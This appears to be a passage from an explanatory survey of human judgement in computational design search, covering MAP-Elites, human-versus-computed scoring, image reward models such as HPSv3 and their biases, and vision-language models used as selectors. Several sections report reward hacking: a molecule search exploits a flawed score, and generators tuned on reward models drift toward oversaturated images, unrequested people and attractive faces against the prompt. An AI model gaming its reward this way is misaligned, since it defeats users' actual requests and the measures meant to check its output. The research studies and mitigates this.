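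The front can also leave out the design a person would like best. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, point out that a program must be told whether more or less of each measure is better, while people often prefer something in the middle. Suppose lamps can be 20 to 60 cm tall and 200 to 1,000 lumens bright, in any combination, and somebody's favourite is 40 cm and 500 lumens. If the program treats taller and brighter as better, the front contains only the tallest, brightest lamp. If it prefers shorter lamps, dimmer lamps or both, the front is still a single lamp with the most extreme height and brightness. The favourite is on none of these four fronts, so the person can't pick it.

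Özer and Wolfert found such losses in some of the six artificial problems they constructed. They recommend asking people for their preferences first and then searching all the designs for the highest combined preference. This finds the favourite by definition, but people must say in advance how much they would like each height and brightness, and many only find out by looking. The front is risky mainly when it uses physical measurements in place of the person's taste, so a simpler remedy is to make the person's own rating one of the measures. The design with the highest rating then always stays on the front, as A does in the example, unless another design has the same rating and performs better.

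### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds, even if some kinds are much worse than others. Its usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. With lamps it could work like this:

1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as how far a lamp can tilt before it falls over. They also choose the features that define a kind, such as height and shade width. Five bands for each feature make a grid of 25 cells.
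2. The program creates some lamps at random, measures them and places each in the cell that matches its height and shade width. If two lamps belong in the same cell, it keeps the more stable one.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the lamp there, by mutation, crossover or both.
4. It measures the new lamp's stability, height and shade width.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the new lamp goes in. If not, the program keeps whichever lamp is more stable and discards the other.
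6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time or has filled enough cells, and then returns the whole grid.

Suppose a short lamp that falls over when tilted 12° produces a taller one that falls over at 9°. An ordinary search for stability would probably discard the taller lamp. MAP-Elites keeps it if the most stable lamp found so far with that height and width falls over at 7°, and it may later lead to a better design. Mouret and Clune report that, partly for this reason, the algorithm often finds a better overall solution than conventional searches, though they describe their experiments as preliminary. The Picbreeder teapot that began as an egg developed in a similar way, but a person had to notice it.

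The finished grid gives a person a varied set of designs to browse. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that researchers first used such algorithms in robotics and later in design, partly to support human creativity. The car-design study by Walton and colleagues, which a later section covers, tested how people use these algorithms.

Within a cell, however, the person's taste has no influence. A lamp that falls over at 12.1° replaces one that falls over at 12.0°, even if the person would have much preferred the old one. Using human ratings as the performance measure would solve this, but users would soon tire and the search would end. If the grid's features are height and shade width, lamps in very different styles compete for the same cell. An empty cell may mean that such a lamp is physically impossible or that the search failed to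 find one.

### Figures and pictures together

Some tools show people both a design and its performance figures, and let them combine the figures with their own judgement. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested how well people do this. The participants were 156 students at an American university, of whom 29 were drone hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. Each participant chose the best AI-generated drone for three tasks, such as monitoring wildfires, from two, eight and 16 options. They chose with interactive 3D pictures, with performance figures in a table and a chart, and with both.

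Xu and colleagues defined the best drone by simulating each one's performance and ranking the drones by how close they came to an ideal in hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. The table shows how often participants chose the top-ranked drone.

| Options | Pictures only | Figures only | Both | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
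| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% |

Participants did best when they saw only numbers, and adding pictures worsened their performance. With pictures alone they did far worse than chance, so the pictures must have led them away from the top-ranked drones. They favoured conventional drones, which are symmetrical and have all their propellers level with the body. In the task with 16 options, 8.8% chose a particular conventional six-propeller drone when they saw only numbers, and 35.6% chose it when they also saw pictures.

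In the task with two options, the top-ranked drone could hover longer than the other (429 seconds against 212) and lift more (50 kg against 27), and it cost less ($657 against $845). No weighting of these measures would favor the other drone. Yet when participants saw pictures as well as figures, 55 of the 155 who had chosen the better drone switched to the more conventional one.

But the study doesn't show that pictures generally harm judgement. All three top-ranked drones had unusual shapes, so a liking for conventional shapes could only lower the participants' scores. The instructions also warned that the designs might not work in real life and asked participants to consider factors that the simulation had left out. One participant rejected the drone with the best figures, saying "I don't think it would actually work in real life". That may have been prejudice or the kind of judgement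 the instructions asked for. The researchers accept that people might see something in a picture that the simulation misses, such as how easy a drone would be to repair.

The ranking also depended on a choice of weights. Xu and colleagues weighted the four measures equally, but two of them were maximum lift and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift counted almost twice. Among the 16 options, the top-ranked drone had the longest hover time and the greatest lift but cost $1,584. The conventional favourite cost $806, and a buyer who cared more about price could reasonably choose it.

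Xu and colleagues suggest letting designers compare the numbers first and see the pictures afterwards, so that they can form a view before an odd shape puts them off. Participants also did worse with more options, but the tasks differed in other ways, so the study can't show how many options are too many.

### When the score and the experts part ways

A computed score can keep rising without people finding the designs any better. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) evolved pictures with an image generator trained on 81,444 artworks. The generator made each picture from a list of 100 numbers, which served as its genotype. One version of the search used the average ratings of five people, who rated 15 pictures in each of 25 generations. The other started from the same pictures but used scores from NIMA, a neural network trained on people's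 ratings of photographs.

Scores rose in both versions. Hall and Yaman then asked 31 other people to compare ten of the best pictures from each version with random pictures from the same generator. The participants preferred the human-guided pictures 60% of the time and the NIMA-guided ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. The NIMA-guided pictures had become blurred, with few clear shapes.

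The human-guided version was partly automatic, because NIMA also helped to select mutations. In a separate test, people preferred pictures improved through NIMA's selection only 51% of the time, so the gain probably came from the human ratings. The gain was modest for about 1,900 ratings, and it was measured on only ten pictures from a single human-guided run. NIMA was trained on photographs, so its failure with art doesn't show that every computed measure of taste would fail.

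Experts can also step in while a scored search is running. *GEMS* (Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for chemists who want to evolve safer molecules, such as antioxidants that do not persist in the environment. The algorithm scores molecules on properties such as predicted activity, toxicity and ease of manufacture. Between generations, a chemist can overrule the score by deleting molecules, redrawing them or choosing which ones to cross, and can also change the weights in the score.

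Robinson and colleagues compared the top 100 molecules from an automatic run with those from a run that an expert steered. Both runs began with the same molecules and the same initial score.

| | Automatic run | Expert-steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the original score | Higher | Lower |
| Molecules for which software found a way to make them | 32 | 65 |
| Different core structures | 3 | 20 |

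The automatic run seems to have exploited a flaw in the score, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Adding hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) to a molecule raises its predicted antioxidant activity, so the search added many. The resulting molecules may be unstable and hard to make, and 49 of the 100 contained a type of chemical group that is a known warning sign of toxicity. The expert-steered molecules had fewer hydroxyl groups, and none contained the group associated with toxicity.

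Three environmental scientists compared the two lists without knowing which was which. They slightly preferred the expert's but said they were very unsure, because nobody has experimental data on similar molecules. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference may also be partly due to luck or to that expert's particular skill. The lower score does not by itself show that the expert did worse, because the expert changed the weights during the run and was no longer aiming for the original score.

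## What happens when many people's ratings become a scoring model?

NIMA, the network whose scores guided Hall and Yaman's pictures until they became blurry, is a reward model, which is a model trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. The preference-learning tools described earlier mostly learn from the person using them. Developers instead train a reward model in advance on many people's judgements, then apply it to images those people haven't seen, for users whose own preferences were not collected.

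### From votes to scores

Building and using a reward model for images usually takes three steps:

1. Collect comparisons: people see two or more images made from the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Fit scores: a neural network takes in a prompt and an image and gives a number, s. Training adjusts the network until the differences between these numbers match the votes as closely as possible.
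3. Use the scores: developers keep only high-scoring images as training data, tune a generator to make images that score well, or rank competing generators.

Step 2 relies on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Like the Thurstone–Mosteller law, it converts the gap between two options' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other, but with a slightly different curve. If A scores 1 higher than B, for example, the chance of choosing A is 73%.

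Here too, only the gaps between scores matter, so a score alone cannot show whether an image is good. *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for cropped photographs by fixing the score of each uncropped original at zero. Raters compared 14 automatic crops of each photograph with one another and with the original. A negative score means that people preferred the original to the crop, and even the best cropping programs sometimes produced such crops. The researchers trained a reward model on the 106,995 comparisons. They used it to choose crops for a training set of over 300,000 photographs, and then to tune a new cropping program.

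### From LAION to Arena

The organisation LAION released its aesthetic predictor in 2022. It is a small network built on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and it rates an image without using the prompt. Later scorers learned from comparisons and took the prompt into account. The amounts of data in the table come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), and the descriptions of the raters' tasks come from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

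| Scorer | What raters had to do | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Rank four images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 comparisons |
| PickScore (2023), from the Pick-a-Pic dataset | Click on whichever of two images they personally preferred | Over 500,000 images, with users' choices |
| Human Preference Score, version 2 (HPSv2, 2023) | Rank four images by a mixture of personal appeal, match to the prompt and quality | 798,000 choices |
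| HPSv3 (2025) | The same | 1.5 million pairs |

A much larger source of ratings in 2026 is Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see images from two competing models and vote for one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes and used it to tune two leading image generators. An AI judge preferred images made after tuning to those made before it 54% of the time when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, and 64% of the time when it had learned from all of them. Ban and colleagues did not rely on the reward model's score alone, for reasons explained below.

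### How 30% of the votes disappear

Suppose 1,000 people compare a polished image with a rough one, and 700 choose the polished one. The best-fitting gap is the one at which the formula gives 70%:

s(polished) − s(rough) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Anyone who knows the gap between the two scores can still work out that 30% chose the rough image. But a generator tuned only to maximise the score will make polished images every time, because they score higher, even if the gap is only 0.01.

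Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. If the original made both styles equally often, the odds of a polished image after tuning are e^(0.85/β) to 1, where β is the penalty's strength. With β = 1, 70% of images are polished, which matches the vote. With β = 0.5 the share is 84%, and with β = 0.1 it is over 99.9%.

Matching the vote is not a good solution either, because the generator still doesn't know who is asking.

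| What the generator does | Users who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|
| Makes every image polished | 70% |
| Makes 70% of images polished, at random | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% |
| Finds out each user's preference first | 100% |

If the generator has to treat everyone alike, always making polished images pleases the most people, but the same 300 people never get the kind of image they prefer.

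Some minority preferences are left out of the scoring model's training data. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of HPSv3 accepted only annotators whose choices agreed with those of professional artists at least 80% of the time. They then trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' shared answer exceeded 95%. A pair that split people 70 to 30 would presumably have been excluded. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old.

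### Asking for an ugly picture

A default that suits the majority is easy to defend when a user has said nothing about style. Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks for a particular style. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that rating guidelines call bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours, blur or a gloomy mood, all of which artists use on purpose. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

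The researchers gave scorers the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked which picture scored higher. The right answer was the picture that followed the prompt better.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No, only on matching images to text | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No, only on matching images to text | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
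| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

Several of the preference scorers started out as CLIP or BLIP, so they probably lost this ability during training on people's preferences. Each newer version of HPS also did worse than the one before.

An AI model decided which answers were right, although it agreed well with human raters (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judging from the published figures, the unconventional picture was the right answer at least nine times in ten, so a scorer that always favoured unconventional pictures would have done well. On a measure that corrects for this, where guessing gives 0.5, BLIP still reached 0.888 but HPSv3 only 0.385.

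Among the generators, DanceFlux, a version of the Flux model tuned partly on HPSv2.1, failed most clearly. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore followed the unusual prompts about as often as the untuned version, so tuning for popular taste evidently doesn't have to override explicit requests. Google's Nano Banana departed furthest from conventional beauty when asked, and Guo and colleagues say it is also excellent at conventional images.

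The results for emotion were similar. The researchers had Nano Banana make pictures of happy people and then edit them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 favoured the matching picture 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness.

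Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings with HPSv3. The paintings averaged 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI images made to look attractive often score 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence than the tests with explicit requests, because HPSv3 predicts what most people would pick, not artistic worth. The results of those tests are more troubling because the user had said what they wanted.

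Guo and colleagues argue that, of the qualities they tested, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical fault, and that even blur can convey motion or feeling. They therefore reject the objection that blur and bad lighting are simply faults. A commercial tool should arguably please most of its customers, and they accept popular taste as a default, but they want it to give way to a specific request. They also warn of "reversed alignment", in which users who keep getting polished images gradually adapt their own taste to the tool, though their experiments did not test for this.

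### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues looked for one bias in the votes. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

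The researchers compared only the real faces in each set, which they assumed to be equally realistic. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when their instructions mentioned only quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so giving a face a high rank may have raised some of the attractiveness ratings.

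Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from these votes. Leaderboards such as Arena's use Elo ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The AI faces led by 124 points when the more attractive ones competed with the less attractive real faces. With the more attractive real faces against the less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points out of 100, compared with 34). The 124-point lead is large compared with the 69 points that one of Ban and colleagues' generators gained from tuning. The simulation covered only faces, so the effect should be smaller on a real leaderboard, where many prompts involve no people.

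To test whether scorers had learned the same bias, the researchers used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features in 100 portraits, one at a time, which produced 16,000 images. Attractiveness was the feature most closely correlated with the score for each of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, at 0.49 to 0.68. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, and that correlation disappeared when each image had a detailed caption. This difference may be because the instructions for ImageReward's raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

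The bias can also override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its output in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which is supposed to reward images that match the prompt. Average attractiveness, as estimated by another AI model, instead rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This bias is fairly easy to reduce. The researchers estimated how much attractiveness added to each score and subtracted that amount. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a separate measure of each bias, so it cannot correct a bias that nobody has looked for.

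### When the score rises and approval falls

A scorer is most reliable for images like the ones its raters saw, but tuning a generator to maximise the score can produce images that are very different. Suppose raters compared images with colour strengths between 0 and 1, and their actual liking for colour strength *x* is 4*x* − *x*². Within that range, the rule "score = 3*x*" fits quite well. Outside it, the score keeps rising with colour strength, while the raters' liking peaks at *x* = 2 and then falls.

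| Colour strength | Score | What people actually think |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

The score and people's liking rise together up to 2, but beyond that the score keeps rising while liking falls. This over-optimisation is a form of the reward hacking that filled the chemists' list with unstable molecules.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) measured this with human votes. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator drew each one, and a scorer picked the best. The scorer was HPSv3, Q-Align (which also scores image quality) or the paper's own, which predicts a particular person's taste. People then made 7,650 comparisons of the results without knowing how each image was made. The last column gives the expected share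 of wins, calculated from the ratings.

| Images | Elo rating | Expected wins against the unoptimised image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own predicted taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for another participant's predicted taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Not optimised | 1016 | – |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised for Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

People therefore liked images selected for a high HPSv3 score less than images made without optimisation. The selected images had drifted towards a generic, oversaturated look. The study used only 18 prompts and personalised images for only six people, but the two general scorers did clearly worse than no optimisation.

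Other researchers have found similar faults by examining the images and comparing different scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues tuned a generator on HPS, and its images became more vivid but less accurate. They also tested scorers on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible errors, such as a duplicated limb. HPS gave the image without visible errors the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the LAION predictor did so in 42%, so neither reliably penalised such errors. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the score used for tuning and a separate PickScore check rose together at first, but PickScore then stalled or fell. The generator had begun to add people nobody had asked for. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but a generator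 tuned on HPSv3 produced a picture that included a person and still scored highly.

The scorers' biases also differ. Yuan and colleagues found that HPSv2 favoured bright, intricate and vividly coloured images, while PickScore did the opposite, although both were trained on human choices. Averaging several scorers made the results more balanced, but some reward hacking remained. Recalibrating the combination reduced the hacking further.

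### Scores that depend on the purpose

One response to these problems is to vary the standard with the image's purpose. *PortraitAes* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first sorts a portrait into one of nine purposes. It then scores the portrait from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including composition, image quality and emotion, and weights the six scores to suit the purpose. Suppose a blurred portrait gets 2 for image quality and 5 for emotion. If the weights for an identity photograph were 80% for image quality and 20% for emotion, the portrait would score 2.6. If those weights were reversed for an artistic portrait, it would score 4.4.

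PortraitAes's scores correlated closely with the reference scores (0.924). But the reference scores came from another AI model that followed rules written by experts, and experts checked the borderline cases. The result shows that a model can apply the experts' rules consistently, but it gives little evidence about whether the people who commissioned the portraits would agree with the scores.

Ban and colleagues also try to infer what the user intends. An AI model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the tuning penalises unrequested additions only if the prompt is labelled strict. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator may add a garden. With this rule, the AI judge chose the tuned images over untuned ones 64% of the time, compared with 60% when the penalty applied to every prompt. The labelling model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that two of the researchers considered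 strict when they labelled a set of 400 themselves.

### Several scores instead of one

Ban and colleagues also score how well an image follows the prompt separately from its popularity. This second score comes from a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images. It answers about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, such as whether a requested object is there. The table shows how often the AI judge preferred images from the tuned generator to those from the untuned one, FLUX.2.

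| What the tuning rewarded | Preferred to untuned images |
|---|---|
| Following the prompt only | 37% |
| Predicted popularity only | 51% |
| Both | 59% |
| Both, with a penalty for unrequested additions to strict prompts | 64% |

Tuning the other generator, Ideogram 4, on predicted popularity alone made its images much worse, and the judge preferred the tuned images only 27% of the time.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the tuned FLUX.2 and found garbled lettering and a drift towards photographic realism in pictures that should have been illustrations. They added detectors for both faults. The detectors can cancel an image's popularity bonus but can't award points, because a generator could learn to exploit those points too. When the researchers let them award points, the share of wins fell from 63% to 53%.

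Human voters on Arena judged three of the tuned models. FLUX.2 gained about 57 Elo points when tuned without the detectors. The final version, which averaged the weights of a model tuned without them and one tuned with them, gained 69, which means it won about 60% of comparisons with the untuned generator. Ideogram 4, also tuned without the detectors, gained about 20. These votes show that the tuning works as a whole, but not how much each separate score contributed. Separate scores should also help a user who writes "rough charcoal sketch", because the checklist can include that requirement, but they don't help a user who likes rough images and doesn't mention it.

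### One person's weights

The remaining reply is to learn each user's taste while they use the tool. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe images with 50 shared dimensions and give every user a personal set of weights:

personal score = (*G* + *b*) · *s*

Here *s* is the list of an image's scores on the 50 dimensions, *G* is the average user's weights, and *b* is how far this user departs from them. In the earlier example, if one dimension is polish, scored 1 for polished and 0 for rough, its weight in *G* might be 0.85. Someone who prefers rough images just as firmly needs a weight of −0.85, so their *b* for polish is −1.7. The program penalises large departures so that a few stray clicks don't distort the result. People with unusual tastes therefore start with the majority's weights and need more choices than others to move away from them.

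Bai and colleagues tested the method on the recorded choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. It predicted about 77% of the choices it had not seen, compared with about 70% when everybody shared the same weights. Predictions also improved for users with only 11 to 20 choices to learn from. The researchers also used the weights to guide an image generator, and the personalised images won 63% of comparisons with ordinary ones. An AI model judged these comparisons using a profile it had written from each user's past choices, and the users never saw the images.

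Maerten and colleagues showed personalised images to the people they were made for. Their results imply that an image optimised for the viewer would beat one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time, a small advantage. Their scorer can also estimate a new user's taste from 15 ratings, but it is least accurate when users disagree, which is when personalisation matters most. For pairs of images on which users disagreed, it predicted 61% of choices correctly for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55% for new users, when guessing would give 50%.

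### Whose judgement is left?

In each Arena vote, a person compares two images they asked for. By the time that vote affects someone else's picture, it is one of about 5 million, and other people have made many decisions about how to use it. Ban and colleagues removed voters they considered careless, tuned only on fluent English prompts with enough detail, and gave equal weight to how popular images were and how closely they followed the prompt. In the cropping study, people supplied all the final answers, but five AI models judged each pair first, and their level of agreement determined how many people would look at it.

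By Baum and Laux's test, the voters were in the loop when the scorer was made, because the scorer could not exist without them. They are not in the loop when the generator makes a new picture, and they cannot object to how it uses their votes. The user is present and can object, but was probably not one of the voters.

The user can still reject an image or choose between several. But if tuning has made every image polished, a person who likes rough ones can only choose the polished image they dislike least. If the site records that choice to train the next reward model, the choice will count as a vote for a polished image.

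## Can an AI model take the human's place as selector?

A reward model applies preferences fixed by its training data. A vision-language model takes written instructions along with the images, so a person can describe what they want and leave the choosing to the model. The model can also judge far more generations than a person could before tiring. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), for example, a vision-language model compared evolving virtual creatures by how well they fitted words like "adorably" and "weirdly".

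### Breeding a chicken

In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) replaced the artist in Mutator with Google's Gemini 1.5. Two of the team, Todd and Latham, built Mutator, and Banarse works at Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.5 is now an old model, so newer ones may avoid some of its faults.

A run starts from a target, such as "a chicken", and a single three-dimensional form, from which the program builds a population of 16. Each generation then has three steps:

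1. The program pairs the 16 forms at random, which gives eight contests.
2. In each contest, Gemini sees one still picture of each form, lists the good and bad features of both, and picks the one that looks more like a chicken or shows more promise of becoming one.
3. The eight winners survive, and the program adds one mutated copy of each.

Gemini makes 1,600 recorded decisions over 200 generations. A run takes about 3 hours and costs about $24, of which $16 is for Gemini and $8 is for the computers. At the 10.71 seconds per pair that Bethi and colleagues measured for paintings, a person would need nearly five hours to make the same comparisons, so using the model saves some time but mainly spares the user tedious work.

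If Gemini judged consistently, the best form would always survive, and the second-best would lose only if paired with the best, a 1 in 15 chance. But with inconsistent judging, a form that wins 90% of its contests has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting ten generations, although its mutated copies may survive.

Mutations shrink almost to nothing by the end of a run, so a rough form with potential is worth keeping only early on. Banarse and colleagues found it essential to tell Gemini how many generations remained.

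### Which picture came first?

Mutator shows a human user all 16 forms at once. Banarse and colleagues first tried showing Gemini between two and 12 images at once, shuffling them 20 times. Gemini favoured the earliest images, and when there were 12 it seemed to overlook some of the later ones completely. The researchers compared six ways of arranging the instructions and images. The best one gave the instructions both before and after the images and numbered every image, but the bias remained whenever there were more than two images.

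Later research found the same bias with two images and newer models. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged pairs correctly 55.3% of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), swapping the two images reversed 60.9% of the verdicts of one model, Qwen 3.5, while asking again without swapping reversed only 10.5%.

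Random pairing should stop this bias from favouring any particular form in Mutator, but the bias still adds noise. A tool can reduce the noise by showing each pair in both orders and accepting a winner only if the answers match. That doubles the number of questions and, with a judge like Qwen 3.5, leaves most pairs undecided. Matching answers seem to be better. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model changed its choice with the order of the images on 54% of prompts. Its picks were only slightly better than random overall, but its advantage over random was more than two and a half times as large on the prompts where it chose the same image in every order.

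### Sea urchins and ammonites

Gemini's choices often led the search to forms that were only partly right and kept it there. One target was a centric diatom, a round microscopic alga with a porous, glassy shell. Gemini soon favoured round, spiky forms that resembled sea urchins, and kept choosing them because the spikes passed for cellular detail. In one run this phase lasted from about generation 13 to 91, shortly before honeycomb patterns appeared. Other runs got stuck on tight, ammonite-like spirals, which the program produces easily. Gemini favoured the spirals so strongly that the forms could not develop legs or heads.

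Such traps occurred even though the researchers had tried to prevent them. Every 20 generations, the program decided two of the eight contests with a formula called PixelScore instead of asking Gemini. PixelScore raises the share of the picture that each visible part covers to the power 0.2 and adds up the results. One part covering half the picture scores 0.87, while two parts that each cover a quarter score 1.52 in total, so the formula favours busier forms.

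A complex starting form that had given human artists plenty of variety worked badly with Gemini, because clutter elsewhere in the picture could hide a promising change. The final runs began with a plain stack of spheres instead.

Banarse and colleagues present chickens, fly heads and a diatom as successes. They count the chameleon, which is still very abstract, among the hardest targets. They do not report testing whether outsiders could name the forms, or comparing Gemini with a human or random selector. Their pictures show that the method can work, but not how much Gemini's judgement contributed.

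### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons by rebuilding Picbreeder for AI users. Ten agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session, an agent saw a sample of up to 100 published images and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents from 15 images a round for 20 rounds and published one image. The researchers fixed the number of rounds because agents that could choose when to publish did so almost immediately.

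Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting six times. They compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, and with runs in which chance made every decision. They used four measures:

- Semantic recall shows how well an archive covers familiar things. For each of 1,824 nouns, a model that compares pictures with text finds the best-matching image, and the measure averages the strength of these matches.
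- Visual coverage shows how varied the images look. A model turns each image into a point, so that similar images lie close together. The program picks 100 points that are far apart and measures how large a sphere around each must be for the spheres to contain every image. With two representatives instead of 100, images at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line would need a radius of 1, and images at 0, 5 and 10 a radius of 5.
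- Semantic coverage applies the same method to one-sentence captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- Tree balance shows how evenly the family tree of published images branches. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

| Selector | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| AI agents, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
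| AI agents, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| AI agents, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default agents came close to people on recall and clearly beat chance. On both measures of variety, they were no better than chance, since the differences of 0.002 and 0.004 are within the margin of error. Their family trees were less balanced than the human one because they kept branching from the same images. But a more balanced tree is not necessarily better, since chance produces the most balanced trees simply by spreading choices evenly.

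The instructions helped the agents on recall. Their prompt was to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", which is almost exactly what recall measures. The experiment keeps NEAT and replaces the people, but it also adds a broad goal, so it does not quite isolate the effect of human selection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both selected the images and wrote the captions used to measure semantic coverage. This matters for the runs with 1,000 personalities, in which the researchers gave the agent a trait before each session, such as "You act like a weary soldier marching towards a destination." Semantic coverage rose slightly above the human level, but noisy, uninterpretable patterns made up 10% to 20% of these archives. A captioning model can describe each such pattern differently, so the noise may count as variety. Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative and suggest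 that future studies ask people to judge the images.

More memory did not reliably help the agents. By default, they could see only the current round and the one before. Agents that could see ten earlier rounds scored 0.079 on recall, slightly below chance, and published a huge number of near-identical soda cans. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

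One of the AI-bred images was a skull, so the researchers could repeat the test in which Kumar and colleagues changed one weight of a network at a time. Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, unlike those from the network trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas single weights did so in the skull that people bred. This is only one picture, and less refined than the human-bred one, but it suggests that part of the order in Picbreeder's networks comes from NEAT or from the gradual search, whether a person or a model selects the images.

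The experiment was expensive. Earle and colleagues estimate that producing an archive of about 10,000 images costs around $10,000 when the agents remember their whole session.

### Would another model choose the same design?

A person who asks an AI selector for "elegant" lamps relies on how that model rates elegance. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, compared six models on 4,950 objects of ten kinds, including chairs, jars and lamps. They rendered every object in plain grey so that colour and material could not influence the result.

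These models turn pictures and words into lists of numbers. To score an object for elegance, the researchers subtracted the list for "messy" from the list for "elegant" and measured how far the object lay in that direction. They then calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on the order of the objects. The last column of the table shows the rough chance that two models put two random objects in the same order, estimated from the average correlation by assuming normally distributed scores.

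| Word pairs | Example | Average correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 | 65% |
| Affective | elegant–messy | 0.36 | 62% |
| Unrelated to shape | loud–quiet | 0.14 | 55% |

The models agreed on affective words almost as well as on geometric ones, partly because their agreement on geometric words was so low. Agreement also varied by object. For the three affective pairs that the researchers tested on every type of object, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. Bux and colleagues suggest that a design tool should offer a "luxurious" slider for jars, where the models agreed fairly well on that word (0.47), but not for bookshelves, where they agreed little (0.10).

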